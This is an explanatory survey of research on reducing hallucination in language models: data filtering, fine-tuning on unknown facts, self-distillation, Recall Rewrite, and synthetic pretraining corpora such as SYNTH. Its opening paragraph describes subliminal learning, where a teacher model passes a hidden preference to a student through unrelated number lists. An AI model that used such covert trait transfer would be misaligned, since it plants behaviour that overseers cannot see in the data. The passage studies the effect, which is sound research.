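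A filter that reads the data can also miss traits that aren't visible in the text. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, a student picks up a trait from its teacher through unrelated data, if the two share a base model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment by instructing a teacher to love a certain animal and having it write only lists of numbers. After a Qwen student trained on 10,000 of these lists, it named the wolf as its favourite animal in up to 50% of its answers, up from 9%. But the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA), and it mostly faded when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those in training. Subliminal learning is probably a minor concern when GPT-4 writes dialogues for a student with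 a different base model.

### Removing answers that ignore their source

*Listen to the Context* (Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues, 2025) removed unfaithful answers, which make claims their source passages don't support. Many of these answers may have been true, so this differs from filtering for accuracy, which tries to remove false answers. The study used ClimateGPT, a model with 7 billion weights that answers questions about climate science from retrieved passages. The passages supported only 30% of the atomic claims in its answers, compared with 48% for Llama 2 Chat, which shares its base model.

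The training data explained much of the problem. People had written the answers, but in one large group of 2,368 examples they had supplied only links to their sources. Software then picked the passages that seemed most relevant, and these supported only 43% of the claims in the answers. In other groups, such as summaries of a text in the prompt, 90% or more of the claims were supported.

These were open-book examples, but if the passage doesn't contain the answer, the student can only predict it from memory or from the question. Each such example trains the student to ignore the passage, even if the answer is correct.

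Thulke and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning without the roughly 3,300 examples that non-experts had written and software had paired with passages. The share of supported claims rose from 30% to 57%. When they also removed the faithful summaries and similar tasks, the share fell to 49%, so those examples had helped. On a second set of questions, about climate policy, the improved model reached 58%, up from 44%.

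The student's own knowledge barely changed. When the models answered without retrieved passages, a wider collection of climate documents supported 59% of the original model's claims and 57% of the new model's. When they answered with passages, it supported 61% of the original model's claims and 69% of the new model's. The cleaner data made the model better at using a source, which made its answers more accurate.

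The cause remains somewhat uncertain because Thulke and colleagues removed a whole category, including about 1,000 examples that were faithful to their passages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the unfaithful ones. GPT-4o did the scoring, and they didn't systematically check its scores against people's. They suggest finding better passages for the unfaithful answers instead of discarding them. This would also be a cleaner test, because the answers would stay the same.

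### Students of grounded dialogues

The mismatch should be rarer if the teacher writes each answer from the passages. Lee and colleagues trained two students on Mixtral's grounded dialogues and compared them with students trained on human-written datasets of similar size. Every student received the relevant passages in its prompt.

The table shows results for Llama 2 13B Chat on questions that the passages could answer. The scores are F1 values out of 100, which measure how many words the student's answer shares with a reference answer and penalise extra words. CoQA appears twice because it has two kinds of reference answer.

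| Test | No further training | Human-written dialogues | Mixtral's dialogues, unfiltered | Mixtral's dialogues, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 32.5 | 36.6 | 39.3 | 39.4 |
| OR-QuAC | 12.2 | 14.5 | 15.3 | 22.5 |
| MultiDoc2Dial | 22.7 | 40.6 | 42.9 | 42.3 |
| CoQA, longer references | 23.6 | 37.8 | 43.0 | 44.1 |
| CoQA, short references | 25.6 | 81.1 | 66.7 | 66.9 |

Mixtral's dialogues produced the better student on all four benchmarks, except when answers were scored against CoQA's short references. Those references average 2.5 tokens, and Mixtral's students wrote longer answers, so they lost points for extra words even when they were right. When annotators compared answers to CoQA questions, they preferred those of the student trained on generated dialogues 66% of the time and those of the other student 7.4%.

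Length affects that preference too. On MultiDoc2Dial, the student trained on Mixtral's dialogues wrote answers averaging 31 tokens, compared with 14 for the student trained on human dialogues. Annotators may have liked the fuller answers for their style as well as their content. The F1 scores are better evidence here, because most of the gains came despite the penalty for length.

The last two columns offer a rough test of accidental errors, because the filter removed answers that Mixtral had judged incorrect. The filter made almost no difference on three benchmarks but raised the OR-QuAC score from 15.3 to 22.5. The OR-QuAC dialogues were noisier because only they used passages from a search program. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to the removal of wrong answers. But the same step also removed the unanswerable questions, so some of the gain may come from the student declining to answer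 less often, which cannot lower the score when every test question has an answer.

That restriction matters especially for hallucination. Lee and colleagues scored unanswerable questions separately, because two of the benchmarks use a fixed phrase such as "I do not have the information" as the correct answer, and the students phrased their refusals in many ways. Word overlap can't distinguish a sensible refusal in different words from an invented answer. The advantage of generated dialogues therefore applies only to finding answers that are in the passages, and doesn't extend to questions like the one about taking children up the lighthouse tower, where the student has to detect that the answer is missing.

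## Fine-tuning experiments on true facts the student does not know

Experiments since 2024 have found that training on true statements can also make a model less accurate if it couldn't already recall them. This complicates grounded generation, because reference texts supply many facts the model can't recall.

### How well a model knows a fact

To study the problem, researchers have to find out what a model knows before they fine-tune it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues did this for PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used short questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia.

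For each question, they showed the model four solved examples of the same type and then asked the question. They did this with ten different sets of examples. Each time they recorded the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token, plus 16 answers sampled with some randomness. That makes 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the facts into four levels:

| Level | Correct answers | Share of facts | Example |
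|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is right with all ten sets | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer is right with some sets | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers are ever right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

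In their main experiments, Gekhman and colleagues count the top three levels as known, a looser standard than reliable recall. The "unknown" label seems accurate, since even after fine-tuning on other questions, the models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

### Slow to learn and harmful once learned

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to answer them with what it had learned in pretraining.

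The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, it had learned all the examples. When half the examples in the dataset were unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether unknown examples lowered accuracy only by taking the place of more useful ones. They deleted the unknown examples and trained on what remained. This made almost no difference to peak accuracy, but after 50 passes through the data, the models that had trained on the unknown examples were clearly less accurate. The unknown examples therefore lowered accuracy themselves, but mostly once the model had learned them.

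A simple formula fitted the results well, explaining 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half the dataset is unknown and the model has learned only the known half, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 40.6% (36.9 + 3.65). If the model then learns the unknown half too, the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%. This drop of 4.2 points matches the measured drop, although both predicted accuracies are more than two points too low.

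The harm also extended to seven types of question that were absent from the training data, where the coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0. Learning the locations of obscure places could therefore make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

A model trained only on unknown facts lost many facts that it had known well. It answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at its peak, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Training on "maybe known" facts gave higher overall accuracy than training on highly known ones (43.6% compared with 40.5%), because it improved recall of other facts that the model knew less securely.

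Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, but wrong answers fell more, from 57% to about 22%. Training for 50 passes no longer reduced the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

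These experiments used one model and questions with short answers. Developers also rarely fine-tune for 50 passes, so the largest losses overstate what would happen in ordinary use.

### Better training text without a better student

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied longer answers in *FLAME*. They had the base model Llama-2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with documents from a search program. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and tested both copies on 183 people, without giving them documents.

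The experiments also included preference training, in which a model sees two answers to the same request and learns to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In one version, the model wrote both answers from memory, and the one with the higher FActScore (the share of claims that a trusted source supports) was preferred. In the other, the preferred answer was written using documents, and the rejected answer came from memory.

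| Model | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model, with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on text from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on text written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference training, both answers from memory | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Preference training, answer with documents preferred | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

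The documents raised the accuracy of the training text by 16 points, but the student trained on that text scored 2.2 points lower than the other student. With only 183 test biographies, that gap could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that the extra accuracy didn't improve the student's score than that it lowered it.

The 18-point gap in preference training is much less likely to be due to chance, but unfamiliar facts may not be the only cause. For the better-scoring version, Lin and colleagues chose the preferred answers with the same measure they used for the test. The other version rewarded anything that distinguished text written with documents from text written without them, which could include a more detailed style. The model trained this way seems to have learned to write as if it were using a document. Its biographies contained about 48 claims on average, compared with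 36, and fewer of them were correct.

Lin and colleagues therefore proposed training a model on its own answers when a request calls for facts, and on human answers otherwise. They combined this with preference training that rewards accuracy. Their full method raised FActScore by 5.6 points over ordinary versions of the same two training stages, with no loss of helpfulness.

### Guessing, capacity or interference

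There are three main explanations for why training on true facts the student does not know does harm. The first is learned guessing, in which a student trained to produce answers it can't recall may learn to give a plausible answer whether or not it knows the right one. The second is limited capacity, in which new facts displace old ones because the weights can store only a limited amount. The third is interference, in which learning a new fact disrupts the student's recall of similar ones.

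Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They first reproduced the basic effect in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, by training it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it had known well peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models scored 11 to 12 points lower than versions trained only on known facts.

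They then invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. In two intermediate groups, identifier fragments replaced one or two pieces of an invented name. Before training, the researchers measured the similarity between the model's internal representations of these names and those of real cities, where 1 would mean that the representations pointed in the same direction.

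The model learned all the invented facts in every group, but it didn't forget the same amount. These are the results for 10,000 new facts:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Invented name, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Invented name, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

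With a million new facts, the loss of old facts was 39 points for invented names and at most 4 for random identifiers. This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the main cause, because a million random identifiers should take up at least as much room as a million names and so push out just as many old facts.

The results are also evidence against learned guessing, though less decisively. Both groups trained the model to answer questions about places it had never encountered, so a general habit of guessing should have done similar harm in both. But the model could have learned to guess only when a question contained something that looked like a name. More importantly, the test covered only facts the model had known, so it measured forgetting rather than how readily the model would make up an opening date for a lighthouse it had never heard of.

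Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with a simplified model of memory, in which each subject has a vector (a list of numbers) that the network uses to look up the answer. When training changes the answer for one subject, the answers for others shift in proportion to how much their vectors overlap with it. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. The approximate probability of forgetting a known fact is

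P(forget) ≈ g( m / (η · √(M · r/d)) )

where g is a function that falls as its input rises, and m is how far the correct answer's score was ahead of the next best before fine-tuning. η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), M is the number of new facts, r is the average squared overlap between their vectors and that of the known subject, and d is the length of the vectors. More new facts do more damage, but only slowly if the overlap is small. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how many points a model will lose.

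Other experiments also show that new facts disrupt old ones, but their results differ on where in the network this happens. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. The models first learned general patterns, such as how common each birthplace was. Their accuracy then stopped improving while they developed the attention patterns (ways of drawing on earlier tokens) that connect a name to its facts. They learned facts about individuals only after that, and at the same time they began giving confident wrong answers about unfamiliar people.

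When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned these models on biographies of new people, accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people only partly prevented this. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a simple network without attention behaved similarly. The damage therefore probably occurred in the feed-forward layers, which store most of the associations between names and facts.

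However, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, did find a change in attention. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on questions about invented people's birth years, death years, degree subjects and universities. When every training example of one type was unknown, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half, and the models paid less attention to the person's name. Adding a penalty for changes to the output of the attention layers reduced the harm, which suggests that the weaker attention was one of its causes.

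The harm in this study spread mainly to questions worded like the training examples. Performance fell by 16.6% on reasoning questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording.

Dang and colleagues also found that much of the lost accuracy could be recovered. They trained models first on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up 20% of the data. This brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and worked better than mixing the same examples at random. The known facts used in training did not include the test facts, so the models couldn't have relearned them at that stage. Many of the test facts were probably still in the weights, but the models had become worse at retrieving them.

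Interference is therefore the best-supported explanation for why models stop answering questions they could answer before. It is still unclear how much of the interference affects the stored facts and how much affects the model's ability to find them.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

A developer who doesn't need the model to learn new facts can train only some of its weights. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers of their small model, it learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept its accuracy on known ones at 93%.

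For developers who do want the model to learn new facts, Kaplan and colleagues propose self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the format of the task, and save a frozen copy of it. They then continue training on both known and unknown facts, with a penalty for departing from the frozen copy's predictions:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · L_distill(θ)

L_distill(θ) = average over examples of (τ²/n) · Σⱼ KL( softmax(aⱼ/τ) ‖ softmax(zⱼ/τ) )

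The terms are as follows:

- θ stands for the weights of the model in training, and L_task is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kaplan and colleagues used 1.
- n is the number of token positions in the example, and j runs over them.
- aⱼ and zⱼ are the scores that the frozen copy and the current model give to every possible token at position j. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.
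- τ is the temperature, here 0.5. A value below 1 exaggerates the differences between likely and unlikely tokens. The factor τ² offsets the effect of the temperature on the size of the training steps.
- KL(p‖q) = Σ p · log(p/q) measures how far the model's probabilities q are from the frozen copy's probabilities p. It is zero if they are identical.

Suppose the frozen copy gives two countries a probability of 0.5 each for an unfamiliar town, and the current model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With τ at 1, that position adds 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, to the sum. The model can still learn the new fact because the ordinary loss rewards it. The penalty discourages the model from changing its other predictions more than necessary.

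With self-distillation, accuracy on known facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak instead of 15. The model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% without self-distillation. Penalising changes to the weights left accuracy on known facts at 81%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. Preserving the model's predictions therefore matters more than keeping its weights close to their old values.

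Kaplan and colleagues also tested self-distillation on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. On 229 questions about facts the model had known well, accuracy fell 7.4 percentage points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation, or about 17 questions compared with 4. A model judge rated the two students' answers to general requests about equally.

The Alpaca result is weaker evidence than it first appears. Both falls are measured from a peak of 86.9%, which the ordinary student reached after three passes. It ended only 2.6 points below the model before fine-tuning, and stopping after the third pass would have avoided the loss. But a developer who watched only the ratings for general requests would have stopped after the fourth, when accuracy had already dropped to 80.3%. Alpaca's answers also contain mistakes, so true facts the student did not know may not have caused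 the whole decline.

### Training only on claims the student can recall

Another approach is to remove unknown facts from the training answers. Kaplan et al. and Gekhman et al. worked mostly with short questions, but a chatbot's answer may contain dozens of claims, only some of which the student knows. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) introduces a method called Recall Rewrite, which checks each claim separately.

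A stronger model (GPT-5 mini) splits each training answer into claims and writes five questions about every claim that depends on factual or similar knowledge. The student's base model answers each question twice, and the stronger model judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one. The stronger model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

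In one example, the request is "what is dark matter" and the original answer says that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model, Qwen3-4B, answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined. All five questions received a contradicting answer and none received a supporting one, so the method removed the claim, even though it is true, and kept the rest of the answer.

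The test can also remove a claim that the model knows. One training answer stated that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Seven of the ten answers supported this and nine gave the right year, but three named the wrong city. This was one more contradiction than the method allows, so it removed the claim. It kept an almost identical claim elsewhere in the analysis because the questions about it happened to mention the previous capital, Kraków.

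Becker and colleagues applied the method to 3,468 human-written answers from the Open Assistant dataset. About 21% of the claims that depended on knowledge were unknown to Qwen3-4B. In a separate experiment, they varied the share of known claims among the claims they kept, using the same requests and the same 302 refusals each time. They then asked each student for biographies of 500 people. The numbers of false claims in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

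| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 69.9 | 2,679 | about 2,500 |
| 50% | 13 | 38.7 | 4,268 | about 6,500 |
| 0% | 4 | 38.4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 |

The FActScores exaggerate the difference in accuracy. Min and colleagues' original measure leaves out requests that a model declines, but Becker and colleagues count every refusal as a fully supported answer. If a student refuses r of the 500 requests and its other answers have an average score of q, its FActScore is

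(100 · r + q · (500 − r)) / 500

For the student trained only on known claims, r is 214, so a score of 69.9 means that q is about 47. For the other two, q is about 37 and 38. The gap of 31 points therefore shrinks to about 10 when only the biographies that the students wrote are counted. Even the remaining gap may not mean that the student trained only on known claims wrote more accurately about the same people, because it could skip the most obscure ones, which would raise its average.

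All three students trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other answers avoided unknown claims learned to refuse often. This result fits learned guessing better than interference, since the biographies test whether a student will write about people it doesn't know. When half of the claims were unknown, the student guessed almost as readily as when all of them were. The comparison is imperfect because the training answers in the 100% group also contained more claims.

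Applying Recall Rewrite to the whole dataset raised the FActScore for biographies from 34.1 to 76.4. Refusals rose from 4 to 252, and correct claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. False claims fell further, from about 9,000 to about 2,000. This trade-off may suit a medical chatbot better than a user who wants a full biography. In a test of instruction following, the student also refused 30 of 541 requests, mostly creative-writing tasks that required few facts.

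Much of the improvement depended on the number of refusals in the training data. When Becker and colleagues cut the refusals from 302 to 100 but still removed the same unknown claims, the score was only 49.7. Later training can also make a model refuse more often. OLMo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, refused 9 of the biography requests after supervised fine-tuning and 229 after preference and reinforcement learning, while its score rose from 34.7 to 72.4.

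Training the model on its own answers, as Lin and colleagues had proposed, didn't help. The student scored 33.4 on biographies, compared with 34.1 for ordinary fine-tuning, and both methods scored 74.4 on a broader set of subjects. A base model's answers include its own mistakes, and this method doesn't remove them. The result is consistent with Lin and colleagues' pilot, where fine-tuning on the model's own text also failed to improve on the base model, and the gain came from preference training. Becker and colleagues tested only fine-tuning.

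### What happens when the reference text is removed

Closed-book dialogues, such as those in RefGPT-Fact, carry these risks for every detail that the student can't recall. The developers' filter for unfamiliar subjects offers little protection, because it tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo recognised a subject rather than whether the student knew about it.

Filtering by what the student knows would be better, but checking this is expensive. Becker and colleagues spent $44 on checking and rewriting 3,468 answers. At the same price per answer, RefGPT-Fact's 100,000 dialogues of three or four turns would cost more than $4,000, and probably much more because their answers are longer. A developer would also have to repeat the check for each new base model.

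Filtering out claims that the student cannot recall would also remove much of what the reference text adds. A student that had never encountered the Kelder Point lighthouse would fail the recall test on nearly every claim in the dialogue's first answer, so the filtered answer would be little more than a refusal.

Open-book dialogues should largely avoid the problem, because the student can read the facts in its prompt. The ClimateGPT experiment suggests that this works only for claims the passage supports. An open-book student also needs a suitable document when people use it, and many chatbots don't have one for every question.

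The size of the effect for RefGPT's dialogues remains uncertain, because the evaluation in *RefGPT* didn't include a student and the experiments on unknown facts used other data. The closest evidence comes from Lin and colleagues' biographies, for which the teacher had documents and the student didn't, but these were single answers, not dialogues, and the difference after fine-tuning was only 2.2 points. A direct test would train one student on RefGPT-Fact as it is, another with the passages restored to the prompts, and a third without the claims the student couldn't recall. It would need to count correct claims, false claims and refusals separately, because a single score might not show that a student had stopped answering.

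## Training from scratch on text generated from reference documents

A developer can also try to use pretraining to teach a student the facts it lacks, since there is room to restate each fact hundreds of times. Since 2023, several projects have used language models to write text for this purpose. In November 2025 the AI company PleIAs released SYNTH, a corpus of generated questions and answers, along with the first models trained on it from scratch. Their training included no web text and no separate fine-tuning stage. *It's All Training*, a later paper by PleIAs and several European universities, describes the corpus and reports tests of the models.

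### How SYNTH turns articles into training text

SYNTH's main reference texts are 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 50,000 are on a list of vital subjects that Wikipedia's editors maintain, and the rest cover law, medicine and chemistry. A program splits the 10,000 most important articles into sections but takes only the opening summary of the other 40,000 on the list. It then generates 100 examples from each segment. The source text has about 80 million tokens and the finished corpus has almost 80 billion, roughly a thousand times as many. Some of the generated tokens belong to tasks that don't restate the articles, such as arithmetic and creative writing.

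Two auxiliary models write the examples that restate the articles, after training on samples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The query model, an adapted version of Gemma 3 12B, writes the user's question. When SYNTH's developers prompted a single large model with rotating instructions, it kept returning to a few phrasings and formats. They therefore draw six constraints at random for each question:

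- **Type:** looking up information, solving a problem, analysing, comparing, predicting or integrating.
- **Complexity:** simple, moderate or complex.
- **User:** an expert, a professional or an informal reader.
- **Result:** positive, negative, absurd or ambiguous.
- **Language:** about 20% of the corpus is not in English.
- **Style:** direct, indirect or spoken (only in a more recent part of the corpus).

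Leaving out language, that makes 648 combinations, so the 100 questions about one passage should differ a good deal.

The result constraint matters most for hallucination. It is positive in 80% of cases, meaning the question has a confident answer. It is negative in 10%, absurd in 5% and ambiguous in 5%, and for these three types the target answer is a refusal, a correction or a hedge. An absurd question about the Kelder Point passage might be "Which king lived in the lighthouse?" SYNTH's developers included these three types because a corpus in which every question has a confident answer would train the student always to give one.

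The second auxiliary model receives the question, its passage and the most similar paragraph elsewhere in the collection. If the passage is about a lighthouse, this might be a paragraph about another lighthouse. The extra paragraph lets the model make connections that the passage alone wouldn't support. The model writes a reasoning trace (the intermediate steps before an answer) and then the answer. The trace uses shorthand, with symbols for logical steps, checks and how certain each point is.

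The student trains on closed-book examples, which contain the question, trace and answer but not the passage. A separate open-book set repeats the questions with up to ten retrieved passages in the prompt, and its answers cite those passages.

### Testing the models on their own source articles

SYNTH's developers trained several models called Baguettotron. One has about 600 million weights and was trained on 158 billion tokens, or roughly two passes through the corpus. The largest has 13 billion weights but is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 1 billion of them for each token. It was trained on only 50 billion tokens.

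To measure accuracy, the developers asked each model what it knew about 500 subjects drawn from the source articles. DeepSeek-V3.2 split the answers into atomic claims and labelled each one as supported by the source, contradicted by it, or inconclusive. If S, C and I are the numbers of claims with each label, the two measures are:

precision = S / (S + C)

macro score = S / (S + C + I), averaged over subjects

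Suppose an answer about Kelder Point makes ten claims, of which the source supports four, contradicts one and doesn't settle five. The answer's precision is 80%, because precision ignores claims the source doesn't settle. Its macro score, a measure close to FActScore, is 40%.

| Model | Training tokens | Precision (%) | Macro score (%) | Inconclusive claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | about 36 trillion | 65.7 | 31.6 | 52.6 |
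| Baguettotron-600M | 158 billion | 79.3 | 41.7 | 47.0 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (mixture of experts) | about 5.1 trillion | 82.6 | 33.4 | 59.9 |
| Baguettotron mixture of experts | 50 billion | 81.7 | 46.3 | 43.6 |

Baguettotron-600M beat Qwen3-0.6B on both measures after training on less than 0.5% as much text. The larger Baguettotron was no more precise than OLMoE, which was trained on web text, and led only on the macro score.

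The test favours SYNTH in two ways. First, the corpus contains at least a hundred questions about each of these subjects. Even the mixture-of-experts model, which saw only part of the corpus, had probably trained on dozens of questions about each, whereas a web-trained model may have read about some subjects only a few times. Second, claims were checked against the same text that SYNTH's answers came from. If OLMoE stated a fact about Kelder Point that it had learned from a local newspaper, the claim would count as inconclusive and lower its macro score. Such claims probably explain part of the 13-point gap between the two mixture-of-experts models, since the models had about the same precision.

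### Subjects outside the corpus

The developers then tested the mixture-of-experts model on 600 Wikipedia articles that they hadn't used as sources. They matched these to the original 500 by page views and type of subject, and used a second judge to label each response as an answer or a refusal.

| Model | Subjects | Declined to answer (%) | Precision when it answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron mixture of experts | 500 from the sources | 20 | 82 |
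| Baguettotron mixture of experts | 600 others | 67 | 62 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 500 from the sources | 1 | 83 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 600 others | 7 | 81 |

Baguettotron's precision fell from 82% on subjects from the source articles to 62% on new subjects, which suggests that it had learned those articles and that its accuracy doesn't extend far beyond them. If it had reached 82% by making safe, general claims, such as that a lighthouse stands near the sea, its precision would have held up on the new subjects. For the 302 subjects whose titles never appear in SYNTH, precision fell further, to 55%.

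Baguettotron made fewer errors by refusing to answer, but it also gave much less information. On the 600 new subjects, its answers contained 960 supported claims and 596 contradicted ones. OLMoE's contained about eleven times as many supported claims (10,581) and four times as many contradicted ones (2,459). Baguettotron also refused to answer for about a fifth of the subjects it had trained on.

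Baguettotron probably learned to decline from the 20% of questions without a confident answer. But *It's All Training* doesn't report a model trained without those questions, so the cause is uncertain. It also doesn't report this test for the 600M model.

The certainty symbols in the traces somewhat predict accuracy. When the larger model's trace contained mostly symbols for certainty, an average of 50% of its claims were supported, compared with 41% when it contained mostly symbols for uncertainty. For the 600M model the figures were 44% and 40%, too small a difference to help a user much. In the smallest model, with 56 million weights, the symbols didn't predict accuracy.

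### Separating the data from everything else

Baguettotron and Qwen3 differ in design as well as data. For a fairer comparison, SYNTH's developers trained two more 600M models with the same design and number of training steps. One used English Wikipedia, repeated about 17 times, and the other used educational PDF documents. Neither could produce valid multiple-choice answers at first, so the developers fine-tuned both on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions.

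| Training text | 22 multiple-choice tests (%) | 8 open-ended tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia, then fine-tuning | 26.1 | 10.2 |
| Educational PDFs, then fine-tuning | 25.1 | 13.5 |
| SYNTH only | 42.2 | 24.3 |

The Wikipedia model is the most informative comparison, because it was trained on far more articles than SYNTH draws on. Repeating articles word for word in training evidently didn't make their facts easy to use. The open-ended results are better evidence of this than the multiple-choice results. On multiple-choice questions, both comparison models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and they may not have learned how to take such tests.

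However, unlike plain Wikipedia, SYNTH also contains reasoning, multiple-choice practice and skills from the models that wrote it, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of restating facts. The SYNTH model also took 2,379 GPU-hours, including a share of those used to generate the corpus, compared with about 945 for the Wikipedia model.

In a further experiment, the developers isolated the effect of the reasoning traces by retraining the 600M model on the same questions and answers without them. Its average on the open-ended tests fell from 24.3% to 22.0%, mostly because of drops of 9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, and 10 points on questions about nuclear engineering. Its average on five tests of factual recall fell by only 0.5 points. With one run for each version, small differences mean little, but the traces don't seem necessary for learning facts.

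### Textbooks written from memory

Earlier projects had trained models mainly on generated text, but without giving the teacher a source for its facts. Microsoft's phi-1.5, a 2023 model with 1.3 billion weights, learned mostly from generated textbooks and matched the scores of much larger models. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, followed the same approach with Cosmopedia, an open collection of more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories generated by Mixtral 8x7B. The prompts drew on web pages for topics, but most of the facts had to come from what Mixtral had learned in training.

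*It's All Training* argues that the text from these projects lacked variety because they relied on a single template, textbook writing. This is a little unfair to Cosmopedia, since Hugging Face's post about the dataset recommends avoiding duplicate prompts and varying the source material, format and intended audience. But the training data for later Phi models did include selected web data again.

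The best evidence on generated textbooks comes from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025). Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web and generated text. They had Mistral 7B write textbook chapters from keywords and outlines, and measured each model's loss on varied human-written text. Models trained only on textbooks did clearly worse than models trained only on web text. Models trained on two thirds textbooks also did worse than those trained on web text alone, but models trained on one third textbooks did better after about 20 billion tokens. Kang and colleagues see some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict in these textbook mixtures.

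### Rewriting web pages

Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP) introduced a method that takes less compute in 2024. A small model rewrites existing web pages in a cleaner style or as questions and answers, so most of the facts come from the page. The rewriting can't correct errors on the page, and the small model may add new ones.

Kang and colleagues also tested this method. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text, but a mixture with one third rewritten text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the training budget was large. The two studies measured different things, which may explain why SYNTH succeeded without any web text. A model trained only on questions and answers will be worse at predicting ordinary web pages, even if it is better at answering questions.

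*BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025) compares the two approaches directly, though its publisher sells data curation and was testing its own product. Each model trained on 60% web text and 40% generated text. With 1 billion weights and a trillion training tokens, the WRAP model averaged 52.5% on 14 benchmarks and the Cosmopedia model 52.2%. With 3 billion weights and 180 billion tokens, the Cosmopedia model led by 55.8% to 55.3%. Cosmopedia has about 27 billion tokens, so the first comparison repeated it about 15 times and the second fewer than three. On these benchmarks, text written from memory did about as well as rewritten pages as long as there was enough of it. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice tests and don't measure how often a model makes things up.

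DatologyAI's own dataset did better than both, averaging 57.4% and 60.8%. It contains carefully chosen web pages rewritten in various formats and styles. *BeyondWeb* also reports that simple summaries of web pages could match Cosmopedia, which suggests that generated textbooks help mainly because they contain more information per token, and less because of the teacher model's knowledge.

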